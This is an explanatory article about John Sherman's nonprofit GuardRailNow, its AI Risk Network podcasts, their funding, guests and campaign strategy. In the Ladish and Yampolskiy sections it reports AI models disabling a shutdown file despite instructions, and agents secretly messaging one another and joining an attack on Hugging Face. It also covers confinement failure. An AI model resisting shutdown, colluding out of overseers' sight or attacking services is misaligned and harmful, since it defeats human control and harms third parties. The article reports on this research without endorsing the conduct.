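# GuardRailNow and the AI Risk Network of John Sherman

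## What is GuardRailNow, and how did it grow out of one podcast?

GuardRailNow is a nonprofit in Baltimore, Maryland, that produces podcasts and videos to warn the public that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone. It publishes them as the AI Risk Network on YouTube, podcast services and the newsletter platform Substack. The network's first and main show is *For Humanity*, an interview podcast that John Sherman, a former television reporter, started in autumn 2023. Sherman founded GuardRailNow and is its executive director.

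### Extinction risk, AGI and superintelligence

Extinction risk, the subject of nearly all this work, is the possibility that advanced AI causes the death of all humans. It is the worst case of existential risk, a wider term that also covers the permanent loss of humanity's future. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across the full range of mental tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. *What is AI Extinction Risk?*, an introduction for lay readers by the campaign group ControlAI, describes the upper end of AI capability as systems more capable than any company or nation at everything humans do.

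The argument for worrying about superintelligence is that AI companies are trying to build it, and nobody has a reliable way to control a system that can outthink the people overseeing it. If such a system pursued aims that conflicted with human survival, people might be unable to stop it. Sceptics dispute each of these steps, and even those who accept them disagree widely about how likely extinction is.

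Some people in the field have shared this worry for years. In May 2023 leading AI figures signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023), they kept it to 22 words because they did not necessarily agree on what the threat would look like or how to stop it. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), the San Francisco nonprofit that would later hire Sherman, organised the statement. Concern among AI companies' staff has become more public since then. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including co-founders of Anthropic and the chief scientist of OpenAI, signed an open letter to the US government. They asked it to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. This request for the means to slow down doesn't show how likely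 they think extinction is.

### A reporter, then an advertising man

Sherman worked as an investigative television reporter from 1998 to 2010. He won a Peabody Award, one of the main American honours for broadcasting, a duPont-Columbia Award, a National Emmy and a National Edward R. Murrow Award. He then made his living as founder and chief executive of Storyfarm, a creative video agency that produced films for brands and institutions. The agency also won awards, mostly from the advertising industry.

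Publicity for Sherman's AI work emphasizes his Peabody, but he had been out of television news for about 13 years when he started the podcast. His second career is at least as relevant to what followed. When the AI Risk Network introduced its team to donors, it said Sherman's "expertise in persuasion and narrative design" drove its approach.

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, Sherman read an article in *Time* that alarmed him. It was by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had worked on AI safety for more than 20 years. Yudkowsky argued that building a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth, and he called for a worldwide halt to training the largest models. Sherman told a friend, who profiled him for Brockel Press that November, that he was "an optimist to my core and a lover of technology", and that this one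 article had changed his outlook on the future more than he had thought possible.

Sherman called the show *For Humanity, an AI Safety Podcast*. It ran for about an hour each week and dealt only with human extinction from AGI. He promised listeners "heroes and villains" and some idea of what they could do. Within the next year and a half he changed "AI Safety" to "AI Risk" in the title, but the pitch has otherwise hardly changed. In June 2026, the AI Risk Network's Apple Podcasts listing for *For Humanity* still included the promise of heroes and villains. Nearly three years on, it also kept the 2023 claim that AI's makers admit their work could kill all humans in as little as two to ten years.

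### Dads Against AGI

Sherman first tried to put an organisation behind the podcast with Dads Against AGI Inc., which he co-founded with Louis Berman. Berman is a software executive who worked at Microsoft and the IT services company EPAM Systems before co-founding a firm that makes currency-trading tools. He has written two books on existential risk and lobbies as a volunteer for PauseAI US, a group that wants to halt development of the most powerful AI systems.

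The pair appealed for money on Manifund, a website where charitable projects seek donations. Judging by the podcast's subscriber count, they posted the appeal shortly before the CAIS appointment, when the network did not yet exist. Dads Against AGI promised to spend every dollar on Google and YouTube advertising for episodes and short videos. Sherman wanted to reach parents, workers and other people who would never search for AI risk themselves. He described a "stealth-style" technique, in which short videos open on an unrelated topic, such as a life tip or a surprising fact, and end with a warning about AGI.

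Dads Against AGI had taken in only roughly $30,000 over the previous 12 months, mostly from listeners and subscribers. Manifund's record of Sherman's account shows two further donations to the appeal, of $20,000 and $181, and a withdrawal of $20,000. Sherman's only comment there, "THANK YOU LOUIS!!!!!", suggests that the larger donation came from his co-founder.

There is no public record of whether Dads Against AGI was later renamed GuardRailNow or Sherman set up a second organization. The two had the same founder, podcast and main individual donor.

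### The CAIS appointment

In May 2025 CAIS, which does technical research and advises on policy, hired Sherman as its Director of Public Engagement and national spokesperson for television, radio and print. This was a big step up from hosting a podcast that had raised only about $30,000 in a year.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) also adopted his plan for expansion. Its announcement, *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*, describes a network of new podcasts and sub-brands that would use "humor, parental instinct, and other powerful avenues" to reach people far from academic and policy circles. The plan also included emotional video advertisements, partnerships with influencers, placements in print and local community work. Dan Hendrycks, the executive director of CAIS, said Sherman was building a team there to reach everyday people with "a clear, urgent message". The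 announcement also quotes Sherman's line that extinction means everyone you know and love, "slaughtered", so CAIS must have known how blunt his language was.

CAIS dismissed Sherman soon afterwards over a remark about what members of the public would do to AI laboratories if they understood the danger. News of it spread through a tweet by Liron Shapira, another podcaster on AI risk. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with their money and careers) named dirk discussed it there and called Sherman "a recent hire". The exact date of the dismissal is uncertain, but the network's advertisement for hosts ahead of its launch in July 2025 gave Sherman's title as President of The AI Risk Network and did not mention CAIS, which suggests that he had left within about two months.

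CAIS continued its public outreach, and in June 2026 it announced a new Head of Public Engagement, Rochelle Nadhiri, a former executive at Robinhood and Meta (Center for AI Safety, 2026). Her job is to turn research on frontier AI safety into stories that move people outside the technical community. This is close to Sherman's aim, but it starts from the research, and Nadhiri has two decades of experience in corporate communications and public affairs.

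### The network without CAIS

Sherman went ahead with the plan anyway. In its profile on Idealist, a job board for nonprofits, the AI Risk Network announced five podcast franchises for the summer of 2025 and called itself YouTube's first network for the general public devoted only to AI extinction risk. It also wrote, "We're based in Baltimore, not the bubbles of SF, DC and London."

For the launch, the YouTube channel of Sherman's *For Humanity* was to be renamed the AI Risk Network on 16 July 2025, so that every new show would start with the old show's subscribers, more than 200,000 by the network's count. *Co-Host, Unsafe Mode*, a recruitment notice for a programme aimed at parents, illustrates how the network meant to staff its new shows. The co-host would volunteer one or two hours a week. Applicants needed no expertise, only grave concern about extinction and the ability to speak "clearly,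 calmly, and honestly". The network would send out a camera, lights and a microphone, help to book guests and do all the editing, while Sherman would serve as executive producer and coach the hosts. Under this model, a new host costs almost nothing, and the money goes on production staff and promotion.

The staff list fits that. Besides Sherman, the network named five people to donors on Manifund:

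- Caroline Little, content project manager, who runs the production schedule, deals with vendors and tracks performance;
- Deena Englander, operations manager, who also founded WorkStream Nonprofit, a business that helps charities with their internal systems;
- Sade McDougal, YouTube specialist and content editor;
- Lindsay Jane Langenhoven, content writer and editor;
- Gerry Shom, video editor.

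None of them has a research or policy role. GuardRailNow is a media company set up as a charity, and it relies on its guests and some of its hosts for knowledge of AI.

GuardRailNow is a 501(c)(3), a charity exempt from income tax under that section of the US tax code. Donors can deduct their gifts, but the organization can't campaign for political candidates and can do only limited lobbying. On the donation site Every.org, where it lists its tax number as 99-4857285, GuardRailNow says it wants to explain to the public what fast progress in AI could mean for all of humanity, give ordinary people a say, and encourage leaders to adopt "common-sense AI safety measures". This is much milder than the network's wording on Idealist, where it wrote of systems with "near-term potential to end all life on Earth".

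### Four months of money

The fullest public account of the finances comes from a second Manifund appeal, which Langenhoven posted for the AI Risk Network after the launch. It lists $198,728.20 received to date: $160,000 from CAIS, $25,000 from Berman and $13,824.38 from private donors. (These items add up to $96 more than the stated total.) CAIS thus supplied about 80% of the money and Berman about 13%. Ordinary donors gave about 7%, a very small share for an organisation that wants to speak for ordinary people. Berman's $25,000 may include the $20,000 he seems to have given to Dads Against AGI, in which case the network raised less new money than the total suggests.

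The network's costs were about $50,000 a month, so $198,728 would last about four months. Langenhoven gave the monthly figure when a commenter, Ryan Kidd, asked what further donations would pay for, given that the network already had roughly $200,000. She said they would go towards salaries and advertising for the four shows then running, without saying how much went to each.

Nobody has said publicly whether CAIS paid its $160,000 before or after it dismissed Sherman. If it paid before, the money would be seed funding for a project that CAIS then regarded as its own, which would fit the statement in the hiring announcement that Sherman would build the network "with support from CAIS". If it paid after, that would mean CAIS still wanted the shows to exist, but at a distance from its own name. Kidd's question shows only that the money had arrived by the time four shows were on air.

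The network's online appeals appear to have raised almost nothing. About three months after Langenhoven answered Kidd, Manifund showed no donations and a zero balance in the account behind the second appeal, so the roughly $200,000 that Kidd mentioned must have reached the network some other way. Sherman asked for $300,000, or six months of costs, in his Every.org appeal, *Stand With Us In The Fight To Prevent Human Extinction*. By June 2026 he had raised $250 from one supporter.

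Even so, *For Humanity* was still releasing episodes that month, eleven months after the launch. At $50,000 a month, spending over that period would total $550,000, and the known donations cover a little over a third of that. The network either found other funders or cut its spending sharply. An annual tax return would show which, but none has appeared under GuardRailNow's number.

Over the past decade, wealthy technology donors put hundreds of millions of dollars into trying to persuade elite institutions that existential risk from AI deserved their attention (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). GuardRailNow's known income is about $200,000. Sherman argues for a larger share of the money on the grounds that those donors neglected the general public, and there is some evidence that they did. Research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that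 the public ranks existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships.

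## What do the shows contain, and who appears on them?

The AI Risk Network planned five shows for the summer of 2025. Two of them, *For Humanity* and the news programme *Warning Shots*, were still running in September 2026. *Am I?*, about AI consciousness, slowed down in March 2026 while its hosts finished a film, and no later episode had appeared by June. The comedy show *Last Laugh* seems to have stopped after two episodes, and there is no sign that *Unsafe Mode*, a show for parents, ever released one.

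| Show | Hosts | Usual length | Schedule | Latest known episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *For Humanity* | John Sherman | 50 to 100 minutes | Weekly at first, later about every two weeks | 25 September 2026 |
| *Warning Shots* | Sherman, Liron Shapira, Michael Zafiris | 20 to 40 minutes | Weekly, on Sundays | No. 58, September 2026 |
| *Am I?* | Cameron Berg, Milo Reed | 20 to 60 minutes | Roughly weekly until March 2026 | No. 29, 12 March 2026 |
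| *Last Laugh* | Sherman with three comedians | About an hour | Weekly, as promised | No. 2, 13 August 2025 |
| *Unsafe Mode* | Parents (the network advertised for a co-host) | About an hour, as planned | Every two weeks, as planned | None |

### The two regular shows

In the first three episodes of *For Humanity*, Sherman used clips of researchers such as Yudkowsky to explain two unsolved problems behind the fear of extinction. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend, and interpretability is the problem of understanding what happens inside the system. The first guest in the AI Risk Network's episode list is the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in November 2023, and interviews have been the core of the show since then. The longest in recent years, with Connor Leahy of the AI company Conjecture, lasted almost two and a half hours.

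On *Warning Shots*, Sherman discusses the week's AI news with Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, and Zafiris, who makes videos as Lethal Intelligence. On 22 March 2026 they covered eight subjects in 30 minutes, including chip smuggling, a mosquito-sized surveillance drone and a lawsuit against OpenAI over a school shooting, according to the AI Risk Network's episode notes.

In an episode of the AI Risk Network's *Warning Shots* from about the start of June 2026, Shapira and Sherman disagreed about how AI affects wages, according to the show's notes. Shapira argued that AI makes workers more productive, and that productivity has raised wages for two centuries. Sherman replied that if a hospital lays off 95 of its 100 doctors, the five who remain must compete with 95 unemployed colleagues who will work for less, so pay falls. Shapira conceded that wages rise only where there is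 new demand, as there now is for electricians who wire data centres, and that machines might eventually leave most people with nothing to contribute.

However, all three hosts take extinction risk seriously. They argue about wages, privacy or military use of AI, but rarely about whether the fear of extinction is justified.

### *Am I?*, *Last Laugh* and *Unsafe Mode*

The podcast *Am I?* followed from Sherman's *For Humanity* interview on 5 June 2025 with Cameron Berg, a researcher at the company AE Studio. Berg had asked a leading AI model to focus repeatedly on its own focus, and recorded what it wrote about having a self. He was already working on a documentary also called *Am I?*, and teamed up with Milo Reed, a philosopher, for the podcast.

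In some episodes the two talk alone. In January 2026 they discussed how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, given control of a computer and no instructions, repeatedly looked up research on AI consciousness, including Berg's own. This is evidence of what the model tends to search for, but much weaker evidence that it experiences anything. Other episodes have guests. Lucius Caviola of the University of Cambridge, who studies how people assign moral status to other minds, appeared on the AI Risk Network's *Am I?*. When he asked people to imagine AI systems with human-level minds and rich emotions, most still judged them to matter less morally than an ant.

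*Am I?* took the network beyond the single subject it had advertised, because whether AI can suffer is a different question from whether it will kill everyone. In episode 29, the hosts showed a first clip of their documentary and announced the slowdown (AI Risk Network, *Am I?*). Will, Mitch and colleagues reported in *Functional Emotions and the Pope's Encyclical on AI* that the hosts have since released the documentary. In a July podcast interview, *Is AI Already Conscious?*, Harris (2026) introduced Berg as the founder and director of Reciprocal Research, a nonprofit laboratory.

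*Last Laugh* put Sherman on stage with three stand-up comedians. The first episode came out on 11 August 2025, and the second, with Dan St. Germain, Elizabeth Booker Houston and Jason Weems, came out two days later. The AI Risk Network promised "weekly drops" in the second episode's notes, but the Apple Podcasts listing for the network's *Last Laugh* (2025) has no later episodes.

For *Unsafe Mode*, the AI Risk Network planned conversations about how AI affects family life, from deepfakes (fabricated images or recordings of real people) to the future of school. The network's appeal to donors, *Amplifying AI Extinction Risk Awareness Before Its Too Late*, promised "practical safety steps for families". But only four of the five planned shows were running when Langenhoven replied to Kidd, and *Unsafe Mode* was presumably the one that wasn't.

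The two shows built on the humour and parental instinct mentioned in the Center for AI Safety's announcement did worst. The shows that have lasted are conversations among people who already follow AI closely. They are also cheaper and simpler to make than a stage show with three paid performers, which may explain why they lasted as much as audience taste does.

### Who comes on *For Humanity*

The show gets most of its authority from researchers who worry about extinction. In October 2025 Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, told Sherman that the head of a major AI company had called a Chernobyl-scale AI disaster the best hope for a good future. David Krueger, an AI professor who had just founded the nonprofit Evitable, argued in February 2026 that humanity has less than five years to change course.

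Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic employee who runs the research group Palisade Research, described his team's experiments. The team gave AI models mathematics problems to solve on a virtual computer, and partway through sent a notice that the machine was about to shut down. Models found the file that controlled the shutdown and disabled it so they could finish. The researchers then added an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown even if tasks remained. According to the AI Risk Network's notes from June 2026, the models still rewrote the file "a meaningful share of the time". The notes don't include a percentage, which a listener would need to judge how serious the finding is.

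Elected politicians rarely appear on the shows. New York Assemblymember Alex Bores came on in October 2025 to discuss his RAISE Act, a state bill to regulate the most powerful AI systems. Congressman Bill Foster, a former physicist at the Fermilab particle laboratory, appeared in December. He was interested in ways to verify who is using large amounts of computing power, and worried that encrypted computing would let people or AI systems work undetected.

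Journalists have been among the more independent guests. Jacob Ward, the author of *The Loop*, argued in December 2025 that the more immediate danger is that people will lose the habit of thinking for themselves, and that talking only about extinction puts the public off. Jim VandeHei, co-founder of the news site Axios, appeared in September 2026 and said no when Sherman asked whether he thought AI was more likely than not to kill him.

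CAIS probably dismissed Sherman between 12 May and 5 June 2025. In an interview with Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* on 12 May, he was still presenting his new job at CAIS as a turning point. In the next episode, on 5 June, he announced a "newly funded nonprofit" and said that violence is never acceptable.

Sherman is more of a colleague than an interviewer to the campaigners he talks to. Holly Elmore, the founder of PauseAI US, came on in October 2024, and Maxime Fournes, the new head of PauseAI Global, came on in January 2026. In September 2025 Sherman spoke to two hunger strikers outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a well-funded nonprofit concerned with AI risk, came on in March 2025 to promote a campaign, and Sherman asked him for $10 million to make media projects.

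*For Humanity* differs most from other podcasts on AI risk in its guests from outside the field. In December 2023 Sherman devoted episode 7 to mothers with no technical background. In April 2025 he interviewed a seventh grader, Dylan Pothier, with his mother and his teacher. In February 2026 Dorothy Bartomeo, a mechanic and mother of five, described falling in love with a ChatGPT model she called her "AI husband", and grieving and contacting crisis support when OpenAI withdrew it. More recently Sherman has interviewed people fighting data centres near their homes.

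### The missing sceptics

People who reject extinction risk almost never appear on the show. Its notes describe no guest as a sceptic in the first seven episodes or in those listed from August 2024 on. Listeners mostly hear sceptics' arguments secondhand. Episode 6, in December 2023, used excerpts from a public debate in Toronto in which the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against the idea that AI threatens human existence. Sherman renamed their side "Team Kill Us". In August 2024 he and Shapira went line by line through a *New York Times* column in which David Brooks wrote that people shouldn't fear AI. Brooks did not take part in the episode. In an episode that month on the good case for AI, Sherman and his guest, the software engineer Aubrey Blackburn, discussed how vague that case is.

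Some guests hold views far from Sherman's. Jad Tarifi, who appeared in February 2025, runs a company that hopes to see trillions of robots with AGI by 2035. He comes closest to being an opponent. Daniel Faggella, a guest in September 2024, wanted AGI to become a "worthy successor" to humanity. He has long warned about AI risk, and disagrees with Sherman mainly about what a good outcome would be.

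The shows present a narrow range of views on AI risk. In September 2024, for example, Sherman set up a debate on P(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI leads to catastrophe. Yampolskiy defended 99.999%, Shapira defended 50%, and Sherman started at 75%. Many people who work on AI would put the figure far below 50%, but nobody in the debate represented their view.

*Am I?* did better on this point. In December 2025, Berg and Reed hosted Thad Claggett for 43 minutes. Claggett is an Ohio state representative who believes AI can never be conscious and has written a bill to declare it legally "non-sentient". Sherman could host someone like Mitchell. Without such guests, a newcomer to *For Humanity* cannot tell how well its arguments stand up to an informed critic.

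### Tools and agents: the Yampolskiy interview

Yampolskiy, who directs a cybersecurity laboratory at the University of Louisville, returned on 25 September 2026 to discuss an incident inside OpenAI's test set-up. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, had investigated it. They found that about 1,200 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) had discovered an unsanctioned way to message one another that summer. Around 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Yampolskiy had written in 2012 about how to confine a capable AI system and why that might fail. He told Sherman he could now call the problem "experimentally verified".

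This is fair as far as confinement goes, but it is weaker support for his larger claim that nobody can control a superintelligence, because these agents were not superintelligent.

He proposes that people stop using "AI" for both tools and agents. Someone who loves dogs and someone who hates them, he said, may be picturing a puppy and a pit bull. By his definition, tools are narrow systems, such as a program that removes noise from a recording, and someone can check that the program does only that. Agents are general systems smarter than humans, and he argues that nobody can verify what they will do. He would keep the tools, including the protein-structure prediction that won part of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and ban superintelligent agents through an agreement between the United States and China.

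Sherman objected that narrow tools can become more general as they improve. Yampolskiy agreed, but thought this change would be easier to notice in a narrow system. He said that if his self-driving car began to play chess and discuss philosophy, he would notice and go back to an earlier version. He called the method imperfect but said it would buy time.

The reply works only when new abilities show up in behaviour. A car that had learned to reason about many things but still drove normally would give its owner no reason to go back. Regulators would therefore have to test a tool for abilities it is not supposed to have, and agree on how much generality is too much. Yampolskiy's two words describe what he wants to ban more clearly than how anyone would enforce the ban.

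He also told Sherman that it is lucky researchers understand so little of what happens inside AI models, since a capable system could use that knowledge to improve itself faster. In June, however, Ladish had told Sherman that progress in interpretability, a main branch of safety research, was one of his reasons for hope.

### From slogans to source lists

The written notes to the Yampolskiy interview are more careful than most of what the network has published. In them, the AI Risk Network separates the METR and Redwood findings, which it calls "the verified part", from a bigger story told by Andrew Yang, the former presidential candidate. Yang had said on CNBC that the unnamed head of an AI laboratory told him escaped agents had "planted self-replicating code all over the internet". The network reported that nothing published since had backed this up. It cited a fact check by Cherry Creek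 News, which found a few real traces on public sites but confirmed self-replication only inside the agents' own infrastructure. The network also said that Yampolskiy had not looked into the claim and doubted that live agents were hiding online, though he thought they had probably left messages.

The network deserves credit for publishing the case against a story about AI code loose across the internet, since the story would have suited a show about extinction. Similarly, when it reported President Xi Jinping's call to keep AI under human control, which Yampolskiy had welcomed, it also noted that China's Foreign Ministry had described calls for restraint as "fearmongering".

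Earlier notes were very different. For much of the first year they included a standard paragraph that began, "This podcast is not journalism. But it's not opinion either." Sherman later added that the show was "a long form public service announcement". In the paragraph he promised existing facts but gave no source for the main one, that AI's makers admit the danger. Some notes linked to a guest's research, but most links were for donations, campaign groups and friendly channels. In February 2025, one listed resource was Sherman's own conversation with ChatGPT.

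By late 2025 the notes had become bullet points and hashtags. The notes for the Bores interview in the AI Risk Network's episode list mention unnamed researchers who put the chance of extinction at up to 10%. Longer prose summaries followed in spring 2026. The section-by-section source lists appear only with the interview of 3 September 2026 and the two after it, so it is too early to call them a settled practice. At least one GuardRailNow Substack essay also names its source. *Anthropic Injected a Thought Into* cites the Anthropic paper it describes and gives the paper's success rate, about one trial in five under the best conditions.

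Errors are common in the notes without source lists. In April 2026 the network introduced the film director Daniel Roher as "Oscar-nominated", though he had won an Oscar for *Navalny*. It also gave the title of his new documentary, *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, as *The Apocaloptimist*. Bartomeo's "GPT-4.0" was almost certainly GPT-4o, a different model from GPT-4. An August 2026 summary dates a data-centre fire in Texas to March 2024 but also places it a few months after December 2025.

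The newer lists have a weakness too, because some of their links are second-hand. The network links to a website called HighPlainsPundit for a University of Texas study of water use, and to a law firm's page for figures on battery fires.

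## What does Sherman want the public to believe and do?

Sherman argues that AI companies admit their work could kill everyone, don't understand the systems they build, and can't control them. "Why would we do that?" he asked in an interview for Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an April 2026 article on whether campaigners against AI risk should try to win over the general public.

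He also argues that because the companies are designing AI to learn and explore, it won't stay within the limits its overseers set once it is vastly more intelligent than they are. In April 2026 he asked the film director Daniel Roher why a system a million times smarter than people would tolerate being controlled by them.

### Replies from guests, experts and insiders

Roher answered that a system that intelligent might equally become a benevolent guide. He has a point, since intelligence alone doesn't determine what a system would do with its freedom. But people would still have lost control, and couldn't correct the system if it turned out not to be benevolent.

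Elena Schlossberg, who campaigns against data centres in Virginia, first heard the argument laid out this way when Sherman interviewed her in May. According to the AI Risk Network's notes, she drew on her background as a school counsellor to say that intelligence includes self-awareness, which she doesn't think current models have. She still thought AI could end humanity, through mistakes too big and too fast for anyone to reverse. She compared it to *WarGames*, a film in which a military computer nearly starts a nuclear war, rather than *The Terminator*. Her version is easier to accept than Sherman's because it doesn't depend on a theory of what a superintelligence would want. It also suggests a more modest remedy, keeping unreliable software away from weapons and other critical systems.

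In the most relevant experiment discussed on Sherman's own show, Jeffrey Ladish's shutdown tests, models disabled the off switch to finish their task, so curiosity isn't needed to explain that result either. Ladish also told Sherman that current models don't yet appear to have strong long-term goals. His tests are evidence that a model may ignore a plain instruction, but they are far from evidence that one would kill people.

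Most AI experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, published in spring 2026. They think the forecasts overestimate existing technology and underestimate how complicated the real world is. This objection applies directly to Sherman because his show advertises a danger as little as two years away, though someone could agree with the experts about existing systems and still fear later ones.

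His claim that the companies admit the danger is better supported. Fortune (2026) remarked in April that it is hard to think of another consumer product whose makers have warned so consistently that it might destroy civilisation, and added that fear is also effective marketing. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, publicly resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the industry understands the potential risks but is moving ahead anyway, PBS News Hour reported.

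However, these admissions are vaguer than Sherman's summary of them. In a September 2025 interview, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. That phrase covers much more than extinction, and it has no date, unlike the admission that *For Humanity* advertises.

### Sherman's P(doom)

Sherman's P(doom) changed little overall between September 2024 and September 2026. He put it at 75% in the P(doom) debate he set up in September 2024, and at 75–80% within two to five years in the Roher interview, released on 14 April 2026. In his interview with Jim VandeHei of Axios, released on 15 September 2026, it was about 70%, down from an earlier high of 85%.

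The September figure was Sherman's estimate of the chance that AI would kill him, while the AI Risk Network's April notes refer more loosely to "catastrophic outcomes". His estimate fell in the week that Coxon's resignation made news. VandeHei said the resignation had produced more activity among lawmakers in 24 hours than he had seen since the advent of AI. Sherman was probably responding to the lawmakers' reaction, since a researcher's warning by itself might be expected to raise his estimate. If so, his P(doom) depends at least as much on whether he thinks people will act as on the technology.

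VandeHei's lower estimate also had little to do with the technology. He said he is an optimist by temperament and that people underestimate their ability to adapt under pressure, citing the Civil War and Cold War nuclear arms control. Sherman replied that luck had played a large part in those successes.

Neither man offered a calculation. Sherman's number is best read as a measure of how worried he is, although on the timeline in his April version, the catastrophe should come by spring 2031.

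### Extinction first, or the harms people already feel?

Campaigners disagree about whether to tell newcomers straight away that AI may kill them or to begin with harms they already recognise. Sherman debated this with Max Winga of ControlAI at PauseCon, a gathering of PauseAI volunteers in Brussels, and released the recording on 15 March 2026. The AI Risk Network didn't specify in its notes who took which side, but Sherman almost certainly argued for starting with present harms and Winga for starting with extinction. Sherman favoured starting with present harms in his Transformer interview a few weeks later, and ControlAI has worked with video makers on titles such as "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You".

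Sherman told the volunteers that nothing they were doing was working fast enough. According to the notes, about 80% of the public supported them, yet almost nobody was turning up. The notes don't identify the poll or its question, and people can want rules for AI without believing that it will kill them. Still, if most people already agree with the campaigners, it makes sense to look for ways to get them to act.

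Later that month Sherman interviewed Philip Trippenbach, strategy director of the Seismic Foundation, who spent a decade in journalism at the CBC and BBC and another in communications for global brands. Trippenbach said campaigners need different messages for different audiences. He used Google search data to argue that interest in how AI affects jobs, children and suicide was overtaking interest in AI and extinction. He suggested that campaigners might move more people by talking about unfairness than by warning of death.

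This fits Seismic's 2025 poll, in which existential risk ranked low. Transformer reported that this was true in every demographic group. But the ranking doesn't settle the argument between Sherman and Winga. If people have heard the case for extinction risk and don't find it pressing, campaigners should start with something else. If they have never heard it properly, the low ranking is a reason to make the case more often.

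Sherman told Transformer that extinction remains his main concern but that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". The article illustrates this with an imagined family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about AI at his office, a data centre is going up behind the local school, one child spends hours on ChatGPT and another wants to leave college for construction work. Sherman would run "full speed ahead" towards all of these issues. Maxime Fournes of PauseAI Global had made a similar case to him in January, describing job losses and harm to young people as routes into concern about extinction. Sherman wants ordinary people to carry the message into their own communities, because he thinks AI safety specialists sound like foreigners there.

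The commentator Anton Leicht thinks that a movement which takes up everyone's complaints will eventually drop extinction, the one issue it exists for. He also thinks that measures which attract supporters, such as a ban on new data centres, may make poor policy. He sees AI safety's main assets as its credibility with experts and the public's mild support for regulation, and thinks a badly run popular movement could damage both. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replied that Congress will legislate on AI in any case, and that the groups which organise will shape the result.

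McCoy's argument is a good reason for campaigners to organise, but it doesn't resolve Leicht's worry about what they would end up organising for. Sherman's work in 2026 shows why that worry is reasonable.

### The turn to data centres

Sherman released at least four episodes about data centres between May and September 2026. In the first, Schlossberg described how she founded a local coalition in Prince William County after Amazon proposed a site there in 2014. The coalition fought Amazon and the utility Dominion Energy over a transmission line for four years, and won after showing that 97% of the line's power would go to Amazon. She wants to slow AI by making the companies pay for their own infrastructure, since she thinks they are already short of money relative to their debts.

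In late August a former firefighter and emergency manager, identified only as Gary in the AI Risk Network's notes, talked about a battery fire at a data centre near his home in Round Rock, Texas. The fire took 44 firefighters just under five hours to control. Gary said that such a fire can need one to two million gallons of water. A rural tanker carries 2,000 or 3,000 gallons, so delivering a million could take 500 trips. He thinks fire risk persuades officials because developers have prepared answers about noise and water but not yet about fire.

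David Senter, a Texas farmer who leads the American Agriculture Movement, followed on 3 September. He talked about wells running dry and about a volunteer fire chief whose only plan for a data-centre fire was to "watch it burn". The episode notes also cite a poll by Heatmap News and Embold Research, in which 75% of Americans opposed a data centre near their home, up from about 43% a year earlier.

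This probably appeals to Sherman because the opponents come from both parties, turn up to meetings, and sometimes win. He told Ladish that when a town in Indiana or New Jersey stops one of the world's largest companies, it becomes harder to believe that the public is powerless. Changing that belief matters more to him than winning the argument about superintelligence. He told Transformer, "It's about persuading people that they can make a difference."

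But a company could meet nearly all of these complaints without making AI any safer. It could house its batteries in a separate building, supply its own water, pay for its own power lines, and still use the site to train a superintelligence. Roman Yampolskiy, whose view of AI is as bleak as anyone's on the show, told Sherman that he opposes computing power only when it is used to build a replacement for humanity.

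Blocking sites might still delay dangerous AI. Jon Billow, who helps run a firm that makes electrical equipment for data centres, told Sherman in May that shortages were already delaying construction badly. He estimated that a project promised within a year would take five to seven years. Local opposition would add to that delay, unless developers moved to a more welcoming county. But AI companies may not need new data centres to build something dangerous, a topic the network reserved for paying subscribers. If better software on existing machines is enough, stopping construction will not prevent the outcome Sherman fears most.

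The show's description of itself is therefore badly out of date. In October 2026 the podcast listing still called *For Humanity* "solely about the threat of human extinction from AGI", but the notes to the Senter interview don't mention extinction. That threat may still be Sherman's only reason for making the show, but much of what it covered in late summer was about aquifers and fire codes.

Sherman was open about his purpose with Schlossberg. He made the extinction argument to her on air and asked how people would react if he spent ten minutes on it at one of her meetings. She was encouraging, and said that people's eyes open once they hear the full picture. This approach is more honest than the "stealth-style" videos he once planned. It also tests his strategy better, because campaigning on other issues is only useful if some of the people it attracts go on to worry about extinction.

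### Making unsafe AI bad for business

Sherman doesn't think that laws and treaties alone will protect people. He discussed this most fully in January 2026 with Peter Sparber, who helped the tobacco industry fight regulation. According to the AI Risk Network's notes, Sparber said that AI companies are using the same methods of delaying enforcement, winning over regulators and waiting for public anger to pass. He argued that campaigners should instead put pressure on the companies' directors through lawsuits, nervous investors, local resistance and safety standards set by outside bodies. Sherman describes the aim as making "unsafe AI bad for business".

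Sparber knows from experience how an industry escapes regulation, but his alternative still depends on governments, because courts impose liability and counties refuse permits. One of the largest setbacks for data-centre developers in 2026 came from New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, who issued an executive order imposing a one-year moratorium on new sites above 50 megawatts, as Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* reported in July. Sherman's plan therefore also relies on law, but more of that law is local, and it puts pressure on the companies from more directions.

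Business pressure also works better against some harms than others. A company can expect lawsuits if its chatbot injures a child. But nobody would be left to file a lawsuit after human extinction, so fear of liability would restrain a company only if smaller accidents came first or if investors took the risk of extinction seriously.

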